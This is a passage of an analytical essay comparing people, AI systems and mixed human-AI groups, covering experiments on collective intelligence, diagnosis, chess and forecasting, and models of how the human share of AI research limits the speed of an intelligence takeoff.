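In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a friendly reply, the network scientist Petter Holme pointed out that groups have ways of becoming stupid as well as intelligent. Perhaps a surplus of collective intelligence carried humanity to its present state of knowledge, and the two forces now roughly cancel. If so, connecting a great many AI agents might not get anybody much further. Holme doesn't claim to know this, and he thinks people should stop basing arguments about AI agents on analogies with human society, since agents may soon have little in common with people. He also distrusts promises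 of breakthroughs from people with a stake in them. (All three authors of the essay belong to a research team at Google.)

I think Holme is right about the analogy, but the argument has a more damaging gap. The history supports the claim that the next jump will be social much better than the claim that it will include both humans and AIs. Earlier societies had only human members because there were no AIs to include.

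### Are groups already superintelligent?

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks that people have had superintelligence for thousands of years. Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports his view that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures have capabilities that individual humans lack. One of his examples is Kaizen, the Japanese practice of giving factory workers carefully chosen information about the rest of the production process. Nobody can teach every line worker everything about making a car, but workers who know the right few things about the other steps can improve their own.

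Weyl's account also explains how a group can become less intelligent even if its members don't. He emphasizes *common knowledge*, meaning things that everybody knows, knows that everybody else knows, and so on. According to Columbia's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social*, he argues that groups without it can't coordinate even when their members privately agree. Online propaganda can therefore weaken a society without changing anybody's opinion, by making people unsure what others think.

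Weyl calls a group superintelligent if it outperforms a single person, a far lower standard than Bostrom's. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it offers little reassurance that groups could keep up with AI, because a machine that overtook every corporation would also have overtaken the groups Weyl calls superintelligent.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", say we should compare AI with people who have tools, not with unaided people. Technology has expanded what people can do while their biology has stayed much the same, and AI is one more technology for them to use. On this view, a machine that beats an unaided person at some task is nothing new, because pocket calculators already did that at arithmetic.

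The human side of that comparison improves only as fast as people adopt the tools. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote that adoption "happens at human speed". In his early figures, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours.

Genewein and colleagues see a problem with comparing a superintelligence to a group of people. If the people may use any tool, they could match it at every task by building a superintelligence of their own and asking it for the answer. The DeepMind report therefore sets a fixed standard. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must finish perhaps ten times sooner.

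The report also considers setting the bar at human obsolescence, which could be well above the fixed standard if people keep contributing to very capable systems. Genewein and colleagues prefer the fixed standard for their purposes, but the obsolescence test is better for judging whether people can keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will use AI, so people with AI will look more and more capable. Only a comparison with the same AI working alone can show how much of that capability comes from the people.

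### Rosenberg's linked groups

The computer scientist Louis Rosenberg argues most directly that people can keep up with AI. In a 2024 essay for VentureBeat, he called linked human groups a "viable pathway for keeping humanity cognitively competitive" after AI has overtaken every individual. His company, Unanimous AI, makes Thinkscape, a chat platform that links people into such groups, and its employees helped run the tests described below.

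Thinkscape is designed to get around the limit on conversation size. It splits a large group into rooms of about five people and puts an AI agent in each. The agent picks out the main points of its room's discussion and passes them to agents in other rooms, which raise them there as if they were participants. This way, an argument can spread through hundreds of people while each talks to only a few. Rosenberg took the idea from fish schools, where each fish reacts only to its nearest neighbours.

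Rosenberg and colleagues tested the platform in 2024 on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern. Groups of about 35, in seven linked rooms, had up to four minutes for each puzzle and got 80.5 per cent right. A separate sample of 35 people who took the test alone averaged 45.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 18.6. The linked groups scored 1.87 standard deviations above that average. A standard deviation is 15 IQ points, so the company reports a group IQ of 128.

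The researchers also simulated a vote. They drew answers at random from the people who had worked alone, took the most popular answer in each simulated room, and then took the most popular across rooms. This method scored 64.1 per cent, or an IQ of 115, so voting without any conversation accounts for 15 of the 28 extra points. The other 13 may come from the links between rooms or from ordinary discussion, in which someone who spots the pattern in a puzzle can explain it to the rest. The study had no groups of five talking in unlinked rooms and no group of 35 in a standard chat, so its results can't separate these two explanations.

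The platform also did well at estimating the number of gumballs in a jar. When the 241 people discussed the jar in 47 linked rooms, their combined estimate was off by 12 per cent, against 25 per cent for the average of their survey answers. GPT-4, given the photograph, was off by 42 per cent. But the people chose from ten answers that the researchers had taken from an earlier crowd's guesses, while GPT-4 had to produce a number without any options. The result could also be luck, since the test used only one jar.

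*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger design. Teams of four or five baseball fans predicted the results of a total of 34 professional games. In half the trials, they had an AI agent that listened, identified what the team didn't know and searched the internet for it. The researchers switched the agent between teams after every question, so each game had predictions made with and without it, and each team worked under both conditions. Teams picked the winner 76.4 per cent of the time with the agent and 60.0 per cent without it, a difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050). A finer measure of error on the same questions was 25 per cent lower with the agent (p = 0.006). The agent made no reliable difference to predictions of the total number of runs.

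This is decent evidence that a team of fans does better when it has help looking things up. It doesn't show how the team compares with AI, because the study didn't have the agent predict the games by itself. The IQ test had no AI competitor either, and the gumball test had only one, a model from 2023. The next section covers experiments that make this comparison.

Rosenberg writes that whether linked people stay ahead of AI for good depends on whether AI keeps accelerating or reaches a plateau. He hopes that collective intelligence will preserve their edge long enough to find some form of protection. I find this position much more believable than the phrase "collective superintelligence" in the titles of his papers.

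### Groups without people

Even if all this is true, people might still fall behind, because AI systems can form groups too. They can pool judgments, divide work and store what they learn, and they may do all of these better than people. Thinkscape already uses AI agents to carry messages between rooms because people can't follow several conversations at once.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow with more computing power. The table compares each one with the situation of a person in a group.

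| Digital advantage | What an AI system can do | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Take in several books in seconds | Learn at roughly ten bits a second |
| Internal speed | Think faster, or along more lines at once, with more computing power | Think at the speed of a brain |
| Working memory | Hold far more, with room to grow | Hold four or five items |
| Independence from hardware | Move to a better computer, perhaps while running | Stay in one brain |
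| Lossless copying | Duplicate its code and its memories, then pause or restart the copies | Train a successor over about twenty years |
| Sharing experience | Pass on complete records and, between copies of one model, what each copy learned from them | Talk and write, which leaves most of it out |

These advantages matter more in a group than in a single machine. An AI-only collective that needs another chemist can copy the one it has, along with its memories, and stop the copy when the work is done, whereas a human laboratory has to find another person. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years of that growth would multiply it by ten billion, enough to run more copies of each AI running today than there are people on earth. If, more cautiously, the cost of a given AI workload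 falls fourfold a year, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. These trends may not last, and better systems may each need far more computing power, so fewer of them could run.

*From AGI to ASI* treats such groups as one of four routes to superintelligence. Many agents of roughly human ability might form a fully automated corporation that solves problems none of them could solve alone. They might work under central direction or organize through markets, using prices and auctions to allocate tasks. Human firms need deep hierarchies partly because a chief executive can't talk to everyone, but an AI chief executive could. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) adds that AIs may find forms of organization too complex for people to join or even understand.

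Groups of AI models still have coordination overhead. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes a system that combines the answers of several AI models. The system limits groups to between 5 and 19 members because larger ones add overhead for little benefit. But its designers can quickly try another size without moving people to new jobs.

The more serious weakness of AI-only collectives is that their members may be too alike. If a thousand copies of one model make errors with a correlation of 0.9, the averaging formula gives a variance of 0.9 + 0.1/1,000 = 0.9001 times a single copy's, so the typical error is still 95 per cent as large. (The 0.9 is illustrative; the real figure will vary with the task and the model.) Genewein and colleagues say it is an open research question how much identical language models, perhaps with different instructions, can gain from working as a group. They note that specialization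 among today's agents is often superficial and that much of the benefit comes from working in parallel.

That benefit can still be very large. A thousand copies can read a thousand files, or attempt a proof in a thousand ways while a program checks which attempt works. Similar errors do less harm in the proof search, because one success is enough. A single model may also produce useful disagreement. Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, simulate debates between different points of view, and that strengthening these debates made the models more accurate on hard problems. But such debates can't correct a mistake that every side shares.

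People might correct the errors that copies of a model share, if their own mistakes differ from the machines'. Suppose a hundred copies have an error correlation of 0.9, so their average has a variance of 0.901σ². Now add one person who is as accurate as a single copy and whose errors are independent. Giving the person's estimate and the machines' average equal weight nearly halves the variance, to (0.901 + 1)σ²/4, or about 0.475σ². Adding more copies instead could not reduce it below 0.9σ².

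But if the person's error variance is ten times a copy's, the best weighting gives the person only about 8 per cent of the weight and cuts the variance by only about 8 per cent. Equal weighting would then roughly triple it. The person's value depends on making different errors from the copies and being nearly as accurate, and matching their accuracy becomes harder as the machines improve. Another company's AI might also make different errors, at a lower price and without tiring.

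*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that a human-level mind adds nothing to an artificial general intelligence, so the person becomes a "useless bottleneck" and eventually loses control, if only implicitly. The argument holds if the AI can do everything the person can, which is how the paper understands general intelligence, but not for a system that does nine parts of a job brilliantly and the tenth poorly.

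## When people and AI together do better than AI alone

A test of synergy has to score people alone, AI alone and both together on the same cases. If a hospital's doctors make fewer mistakes with diagnostic software, that doesn't show synergy, because the software might make even fewer by itself.

The weaker result, that AI helps people, still matters in practice. Where the law requires a doctor to sign off on every diagnosis, a hospital can't run the AI alone, so it only needs to know whether its doctors do better with AI. But we can't infer from that result whether people can still add something to a system that already outperforms them.

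### How accurate a weaker judge has to be

Suppose an AI and a person each estimate next year's wheat harvest, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The AI's typical error is *a*, the person's is *h*, and the correlation between their errors is *c*. Somebody combines the two estimates, giving the person's a weight of *w* and the AI's a weight of 1 − *w*. The error variance of the result is:

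*V* = (1 − *w*)²*a*² + *w*²*h*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*cah*

With no weight on the person, *V* is simply *a*². The slope of *V* at that point is 2*a*(*ch* − *a*), so a little weight on the person reduces the error only if *ch* is smaller than *a*, or:

*c* < *a*/*h*

The correlation of their errors must be below the ratio of the AI's error to the person's. If it isn't, a larger positive weight won't help either, because *V* is a parabola with a single lowest point. That point is at:

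*w* = *a*(*a* − *ch*)/(*a*² + *h*² − 2*cah*)

If a person's errors are three times as large as the AI's, giving their answer positive weight helps only when the correlation between the two sets of errors, *c*, is below one third. If *c* is zero, the best weight for the person is 10 per cent, and the combined estimate has a typical error about 5 per cent smaller than the AI's. If *c* is 0.2, the best weight is under 5 per cent and the gain is about 1 per cent. Above one third, the best weight is negative, which means moving the estimate slightly away from the person's answer, but nobody knows *c* precisely enough to try that in practice.

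If someone starts from the AI's answer and adds a few independent mistakes of their own, the correlation between their errors and the AI's is exactly the threshold, *a*/*h*. Their answer then adds nothing for anyone who already has the AI's. To help, a weaker judge has to know something that the AI's answer doesn't contain, which is a good reason to ask for the person's estimate before showing them the AI's.

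As the AI improves and the person doesn't, the condition becomes stricter and the most that the person could add becomes smaller.

| Person's typical error compared with the AI's | Correlation must be below | Largest possible cut in the AI's typical error (correlation of zero) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 29% |
| 2 times | 0.50 | 11% |
| 3 times | 0.33 | 5% |
| 6 times | 0.17 | 1.4% |
| 10 times | 0.10 | 0.5% |

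These gains also depend on knowing the right weights. If a person whose errors are three times as large as the AI's got half the weight, the combined estimate would be about 58 per cent worse than the AI's, even if the person's errors and the AI's were uncorrelated.

The formula uses the same weight in every case, so a person who knows when to overrule the AI can do better than the formula. A radiologist who is worse than the software overall might notice that it makes mistakes on patients with metal implants, and overrule it only on those patients. Together they do better than the software alone if the radiologist is right more often than the software in the cases where they overrule it.

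### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) has been the standard reference for several years. This meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

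The average combines opposite results. People and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI to begin with, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same interface and the same pool of participants. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent, four points below the AI alone. When the task was to classify photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain the pattern, since in over 95 per cent of the systems they studied, a person made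 the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion.

Much of this evidence therefore concerns one way of working together, possibly a bad one. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. These showed a small gain (0.22) that could easily be due to chance. Tasks in which participants created something, such as a text or an image, also showed a gain (0.19) that could be due to chance, while tasks with a fixed set of options showed a clear loss.

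Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers from 420. The combinations beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better partner by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the intervals overlap too much to show a trend.

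The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work, 30 papers at each step. They also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the experiments must have used models much less capable than those of late 2026. Measuring synergy also requires a score for the AI alone, so neither synergy figure covers tasks that the AI can't do by itself, which is where people should add most. In the newer analysis, only 54 of the 451 experiments had such a score, so we can't tell from the other 397 whether the people helped the AI.

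The newer analysis offers some support for dividing the work, because synergy was higher where people and AI handled different sub-tasks, although these experiments may have differed in other ways too. Teaching people when to trust the AI might also help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* found no overall benefit from showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, but a re-analysis of its data, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), suggests that explanations and feedback on results can increase synergy by helping people learn. Feedback plausibly helps because people who never see the right answer can't find out when the AI is wrong.

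### Doctors, models and live teams

The best evidence that weaker judges can improve a stronger AI comes from medicine. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 answers by physicians from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

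A program then merged the lists. It translated every answer into a standard medical vocabulary, so that two names for one disease counted as the same diagnosis. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. The program multiplied these points by a weight based on how accurate each model, or physicians as a group, had been on a separate fifth of the cases.

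Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and all five combined were more accurate than 85 per cent of physicians. Yet adding a single physician's list improved every model, and even the five combined, because physicians and models made different mistakes. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, and a typical physician listed it in 30 to 38 per cent of those. So in at least a tenth of all cases, the physician listed a correct diagnosis that the model had missed. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong answer, whereas two models did so much more often. Because there are tens of thousands of possible disorders, wrong answers tend to differ, so a diagnosis that appears on more than one list is more likely to be correct.

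This is synergy by any definition, and it fits the formula well, as does the finding that the best model gained least from a physician. But the models date from 2023 and 2024, and it isn't safe to assume that physicians would still correct the models of 2026 in a tenth of the cases. The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, so Zöller and colleagues think the gains are probably an upper bound for ordinary practice. The most important limitation is that the physicians and models never worked together. The physicians answered alone, and a program combined the answers with weights that suited them.

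When doctors do the combining themselves, however, they can gain almost nothing from the AI. In a randomized trial published in 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians up to six difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those who had only their usual references. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

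A smaller test of AI for fetal brain scans avoided this problem by fixing the weights in advance. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* reports that the system gave senior clinicians' confidence ratings half the weight and junior clinicians' 30 per cent. Senior clinicians were right 96.8 per cent of the time alone and 98.1 per cent with the AI. The AI alone averaged 97 per cent, but over a different mix of data. The test also used only 100 cases, so the difference amounts to about one patient.

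Trials of larger mixed teams rarely measure how well the AI does alone. In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with nearly 800 professionals at Procter & Gamble, one person with AI developed product ideas about as well as two people without it. This shows AI taking the place of a colleague, but it doesn't show what the remaining person added, because the experiment didn't test AI alone.

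Two reviews from 2026 indicate that people's attitudes toward AI can keep a team from gaining a benefit the AI is able to provide. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) concludes that people and AI complement each other only when their errors are not closely correlated and the people trust the machine neither too much nor too little. It also lists eleven ways to arrange a mixed group, such as one person directing many agents, and labels its predictions for five of them as conjectures. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which bots were better than people at getting a partner to cooperate in a repeated game. The advantage vanished when the partners learned that they were playing a bot.

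### Chess

Controlled experiments show human-AI partnerships at a single point in time, but the history of chess covers one from start to finish. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a six-game match. A year later Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both men used computers.

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that any mixture of people and machines could enter. Several grandmasters took part with strong computers. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs who ran several chess programs on ordinary computers and were good at deciding which one to consult in which position. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong machine alone, and even a strong player with a machine but a worse process.

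The advantage of mixed teams over chess programs alone seems not to have lasted, though people often cite it as if it were permanent. In a 2014 freestyle event, mixed teams reportedly won 53 games against 42 for programs alone. By 2017 a program playing alone had reportedly finished first in a similar tournament, ahead of every mixed team. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and spend days on a move, nearly every game between leading players now ends in a draw. People may still choose openings and manage the computers, but they have very little room to improve on a program's moves.

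People remained useful partners for roughly 17 to 20 years after a machine first beat the world chess champion. This estimate is rough because there were few tournaments and nobody ran a controlled trial. The partnership seems to have lasted because people and programs made mostly different errors. Early programs were very good at calculation but bad at planning, and strong players had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Programs then became much more accurate, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, showed that a machine could also be very good at long-term strategy.

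We can use the formula to roughly estimate how long such a partnership lasts. If the correlation of errors is 0.5, people stop helping when the AI's errors fall below half of theirs. An AI that starts out with the same errors as people therefore has to halve them once. With a correlation of 0.25, it has to halve them twice. How many years this takes depends on how quickly the AI improves, so the partnership could last twenty years in one field and one year in another with the same correlation.

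### Forecasting

Forecasting has moved faster than chess. Entrants in a forecasting tournament give probabilities for events, such as a government passing a law by a certain date, and the organizers score them once the outcome is known. *Superforecasters* are people with an outstanding forecasting record, and in early 2026 they were still ahead of AI. Metaculus (2026), a platform that runs such tournaments, launched a comparison between people and AI in February and projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The professionals also beat the bots in Metaculus's January to April tournament.

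The new systems are mostly ordinary language models with a program that organizes their research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked one, built by the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a 7 per cent probability and its reasons.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

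The win came about nine months before the date Metaculus had projected for overtaking its professionals, but that projection was based on a different test. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes recent tournaments as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests. Only a year earlier, the same forecaster had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

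The September result does not mean the partnership is over. According to the article, top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis, so some of the "human" entries were probably mixed teams. If so, the AIs beat people who had AI help. The AIs also had help from the developers who chose their data and designed how they work. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that FutureSearch still employs a superforecaster, Tom Liptay, although its cofounder says he is "not secure in his job" in the medium term.

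A more encouraging reason is that, according to the formula, combining the estimates of an equally accurate person and AI reduces error whenever the correlation between their errors is below 1. A forecaster whom the AI has only just caught up with can therefore still improve its estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging the two would cut the typical error by about 13 per cent. An experiment could settle the matter by collecting superforecasters' answers before they saw the AI's, combining the two using weights learned from earlier questions, and comparing the result with the AI alone. The tournaments don't make this comparison, so we know that AI has caught up with the best forecasters but not whether their forecasts would still improve the AI's.

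### From games to research

Chess is a poor guide to research because it has fixed rules and an undisputed result, and a program can find its weaknesses by playing millions of games against itself. In biology, a single experiment may take months, and there is no rule for judging which experiments were worth doing.

Forecasting is in between, since its questions come from the real world, but people write them and the answers are settled by what happens. Developers can also test an AI on past events by giving it a snapshot of data from before they happened, then change its instructions and test it again as often as they like. Human forecasters can't be retested this way because they remember the outcomes.

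Where that kind of feedback is missing, AI seems to do worse. A conditional forecast asks what would happen if, say, a city cut its police budget, and if the city doesn't cut it, nobody learns the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, says AI equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional ones. Experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these, though they expected steady improvement and didn't yet have a good measurement.

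This suggests that people will first stop being useful in the parts of research where a computer can easily check the answer, such as proofs and code that has to pass a test. They should stay useful longer in choosing problems and interpreting slow, expensive experiments. This order is a reasonable guess, but it gives little indication of when these changes will happen.

The forecasters' experience also suggests that judgment may not protect human researchers. *Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that people have better judgment than language models about how things tend to go, because they have lived in the world. But the author now thinks this matters less than it seemed. Forecasters often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, and an AI can do in half an hour an analysis that would take the author a week. Scientists may likewise rely on instinct about which experiment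 will work partly because they can't read ten thousand papers.

People can more reliably add value when they have information that the AI doesn't. A technician may know that one machine in the laboratory drifts on hot days, or a doctor may have seen how a patient walked into the room. People lose this advantage once somebody writes the information down for the AI or gives it a sensor that can detect the same thing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that a research team of people and AIs work out who has such information, who is better at each task and when to collect independent opinions before anyone talks. It also recommends sometimes using physical experiments to settle disagreements. These rules are sensible, but the meta-analyses suggest that few of the teams studied so far have followed similar ones.

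### Human obsolescence

People may stop helping at chess decades before they stop helping at biology, so it is hard to say when they have stopped helping in general. Genewein and colleagues say a system has reached human obsolescence when it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people, as measured by a score for general intelligence across a very wide range of tasks. This is the synergy test applied on the largest possible scale. When the test is applied to single fields, a chess program has made people obsolete at chess, but the diagnostic models of 2024 had not made physicians obsolete.

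The DeepMind researchers prefer a fixed standard partly because they think this definition invites the mistaken conclusion that people would be obsolete. They argue that even if people could add no thinking to such a system, it would still take people to use it to produce results that people find useful and worthwhile.

They are right that this role is different in kind. The formula for combining estimates assumes a correct answer that both sides are trying to reach, such as the size of the harvest. When the question is what somebody wants, an AI could predict their choice, but the choice would still be theirs, so a more accurate AI can't replace them as it could replace a less accurate estimator.

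But this is the role of a customer. Car buyers decide which cars are worth building, which gives them real influence over the industry but doesn't make them useful in designing cars. The role also takes few people and little of their time. So the argument supports the claim that people could keep some control over what AI is for, but not that they could match its capability.

The definition has another weakness, which matters more for the speed of a takeoff. A score averaged over a vast range of tasks could be almost the same with and without people even if a few tasks still needed them. If one of those tasks were a step in every AI research project, people would be almost obsolete by the score but would still limit how fast the research could go.

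## How the human share of AI research sets the pace in models of takeoff

Bostrom reduced the speed of a takeoff to one relation:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

He called the effort *optimization power* and the difficulty *recalcitrance*. Effort includes everything that goes into improving an AI system, such as the researchers' work, their computers, and any work the system does on itself. Difficulty is high when a lot of skilled effort produces little improvement. If a laboratory doubles its effort while the next improvement becomes twice as hard to find, its AI system keeps improving at the same rate.

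Until a system can do research, people do the work of improving it, using ordinary software, chips and weaker AI. The pace therefore depends on how many good researchers a project can hire and how well it can equip them. As the system improves, it takes over more of this work. Bostrom's *crossover* is the point after which most of the effort to improve the system comes from the system itself.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see the early stages of Good's loop in the way researchers at today's laboratories use AI, while others see people using tools. Both can be right, because a loop exists as soon as AI contributes anything to AI research. It is harder to say how strong the loop has to be before it changes the pace of research.

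Crossover doesn't measure how much research still depends on people, because it treats human and AI effort as interchangeable. Suppose people supply 100 units of effort and AI supplies 900. If both do the same kind of work, the laboratory is far past crossover and would lose only a tenth of its speed if all the people stopped working. But if the people do a step that the AI can't do, research would stop without them.

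### The last tenth of the work

Let *h* now stand for the share of research that still needs people, measured by how long the tasks used to take. Suppose a project needs every one of its tasks, and AI does all the others instantly. A project that used to take 100 days then takes 100 × *h* days, so the speed-up is at most:

1/*h*

If a project would take people 100 days, and AI instantly does all but the 10 per cent of the work that needs people, the project takes ten days, which is ten times as fast. If only 1 per cent needs people, it takes one day, which is 100 times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Real AI takes time too. If it did 90 per cent of the work ten times as fast as people, the project would take 19 days, which is only about five times as fast.

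The formula implies that most of the gain comes late. If AI takes over ten percentage points of the original work each year, research can run at most 1.1 times as fast after one year, 2 times as fast after five and 10 times as fast after nine. In the tenth year AI takes over the last human tasks, and the limit disappears. The laboratory's output would show modest gains for years and then a leap, even though AI took over work at a constant rate.

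However, the leap depends on that steady ten points a year. If AI instead took over half of the *remaining* human work each year, the limit would double every year, which is very fast but involves no sudden jump. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar assumption, that each advance removes a constant proportion of what is left. The formula therefore shows that the last few tasks have a very large effect on the limit, but it doesn't predict when AI will learn to do them.

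It also assumes that people can move to the tasks that remain. Suppose ten of a laboratory's hundred researchers judge experiments and the other ninety write code. If AI takes over the code and the ninety can't judge experiments, the ten will judge no more experiments than before, so the laboratory's output won't rise.

On the other hand, a laboratory can often do more of one task to make up for less of another. If it is short of people to judge experiments, it might have AI run a thousand cheap trials and show people only the most promising. Economists measure how easily this works by the *elasticity of substitution*, written here as *s*. At zero, no amount of one task makes up for a shortage of another. For values from zero up to one, Tadepalli's model gives this limit on the speed-up:

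(1/*h*)<sup>1/(1 − *s*)</sup>

When *s* = 0, the limit is 1/*h*, as in the simpler calculation. It rises steeply as substitution gets easier, and at *s* = 1 there is no limit.

| Share of research that needs people | No substitution (*s* = 0) | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times | 370 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 130,000 times |

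Tadepalli uses 0.61 as a central value but lets it range from 0 to 0.83 because studies disagree widely. Over that range, a human share of 10 per cent could mean a limit anywhere from ten times to more than 700,000 times. So if a laboratory announces that AI now does 90 per cent of its research, we can infer very little about how fast it could go.

The large figures in the table also assume unlimited AI labour. Suppose the AI can do as much work as 99 copies of the human staff, while 10 per cent of the tasks still need people. Tadepalli's model then gives a speed-up of about 68 times at *s* = 0.61, well short of the limit of 370. With no substitution, it gives a speed-up of ten times.

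The time people take to do their share of the research matters, as well as the size of that share. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. In that model, the self-improvement loop can be nearly closed while people still play a substantial part in it, provided the laboratory evaluates and uses the AI's contributions efficiently.

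### When each improvement pays for the next

Growth keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than the rising difficulty of research slows it down. A one-time speed-up isn't enough, because a laboratory that became ten times as fast and then got no faster would soon use up the easier discoveries and might slow down again.

Economists write this as a version of Bostrom's relation. Let *A* be AI capability and *R* the total input to research. Apart from a constant, the growth rate of *A* is:

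*R*<sup>λ</sup>/*A*<sup>β</sup>

The top line is effort and the bottom line is difficulty. The exponent λ is the return to research input. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and copies of an AI may too. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as AI improves.

Now suppose that research input grows as *A*<sup>θ</sup>, where θ is the weight of AI in research. If θ is 0.7, a 1 per cent improvement in AI raises research input by 0.7 per cent. Substituting this for *R* gives a growth rate proportional to:

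*A*<sup>θλ − β</sup>

When the exponent is positive, growth speeds up as AI improves, so the condition for acceleration is θλ > β.

People's remaining weight can prevent this. If, for illustration, λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, then when AI does all the research, θ is 1 and θλ is 0.8. This exceeds β, so each doubling of capability raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent. If people's work has a weight of 0.3, θ is 0.7 and θλ is 0.56, just below β, so each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 3 per cent.

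That small difference has a large effect over time. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, the tenth takes about 15 months with people in the loop and about three and a half months without them. In the fully automated case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula reaches infinite capability in under eight years. Real capability can't become infinite, and Genewein and colleagues note that growth in finite systems usually levels off into an S-shaped curve long before that point, though nobody knows where AI research would level off.

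The people in this example prevent acceleration because they don't become faster or more numerous when the AI improves. Anything else that stays fixed has the same effect, including the chips a laboratory uses for experiments. So removing all the human researchers wouldn't necessarily raise θ to 1.

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio can be estimated from growth rates. While the growth rate is steady, *R*<sup>λ</sup>/*A*<sup>β</sup> must be constant, so λ times the growth rate of research input equals β times the growth rate of capability. The ratio λ/β is therefore the growth rate of capability divided by that of research input. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes comparing these rates as the conventional test. If algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, full automation should set off an explosion.

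Acceleration requires θ to exceed 1 divided by the ratio, which limits how much weight people could keep. Tadepalli lists published estimates of the ratio for several kinds of software. With one estimate for language models, 1.89, acceleration could occur even if people and other fixed inputs had a combined weight of 47 per cent. With an estimate of 1.2, from computer vision, they could have only about 17 per cent. With an estimate of 0.83, from computer chess, even full automation wouldn't produce acceleration. These differences are larger than any change a laboratory could make to people's weight by keeping or dismissing a few researchers.

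### A shrinking share

The formula treats θ as fixed, but the bottleneck model implies that it changes. If people must do 10 per cent of the tasks and nothing can replace those tasks, extra AI work eventually adds almost nothing and θ falls towards zero. A laboratory might accelerate for a few years and then stall because its AI has to wait for people to finish their tasks.

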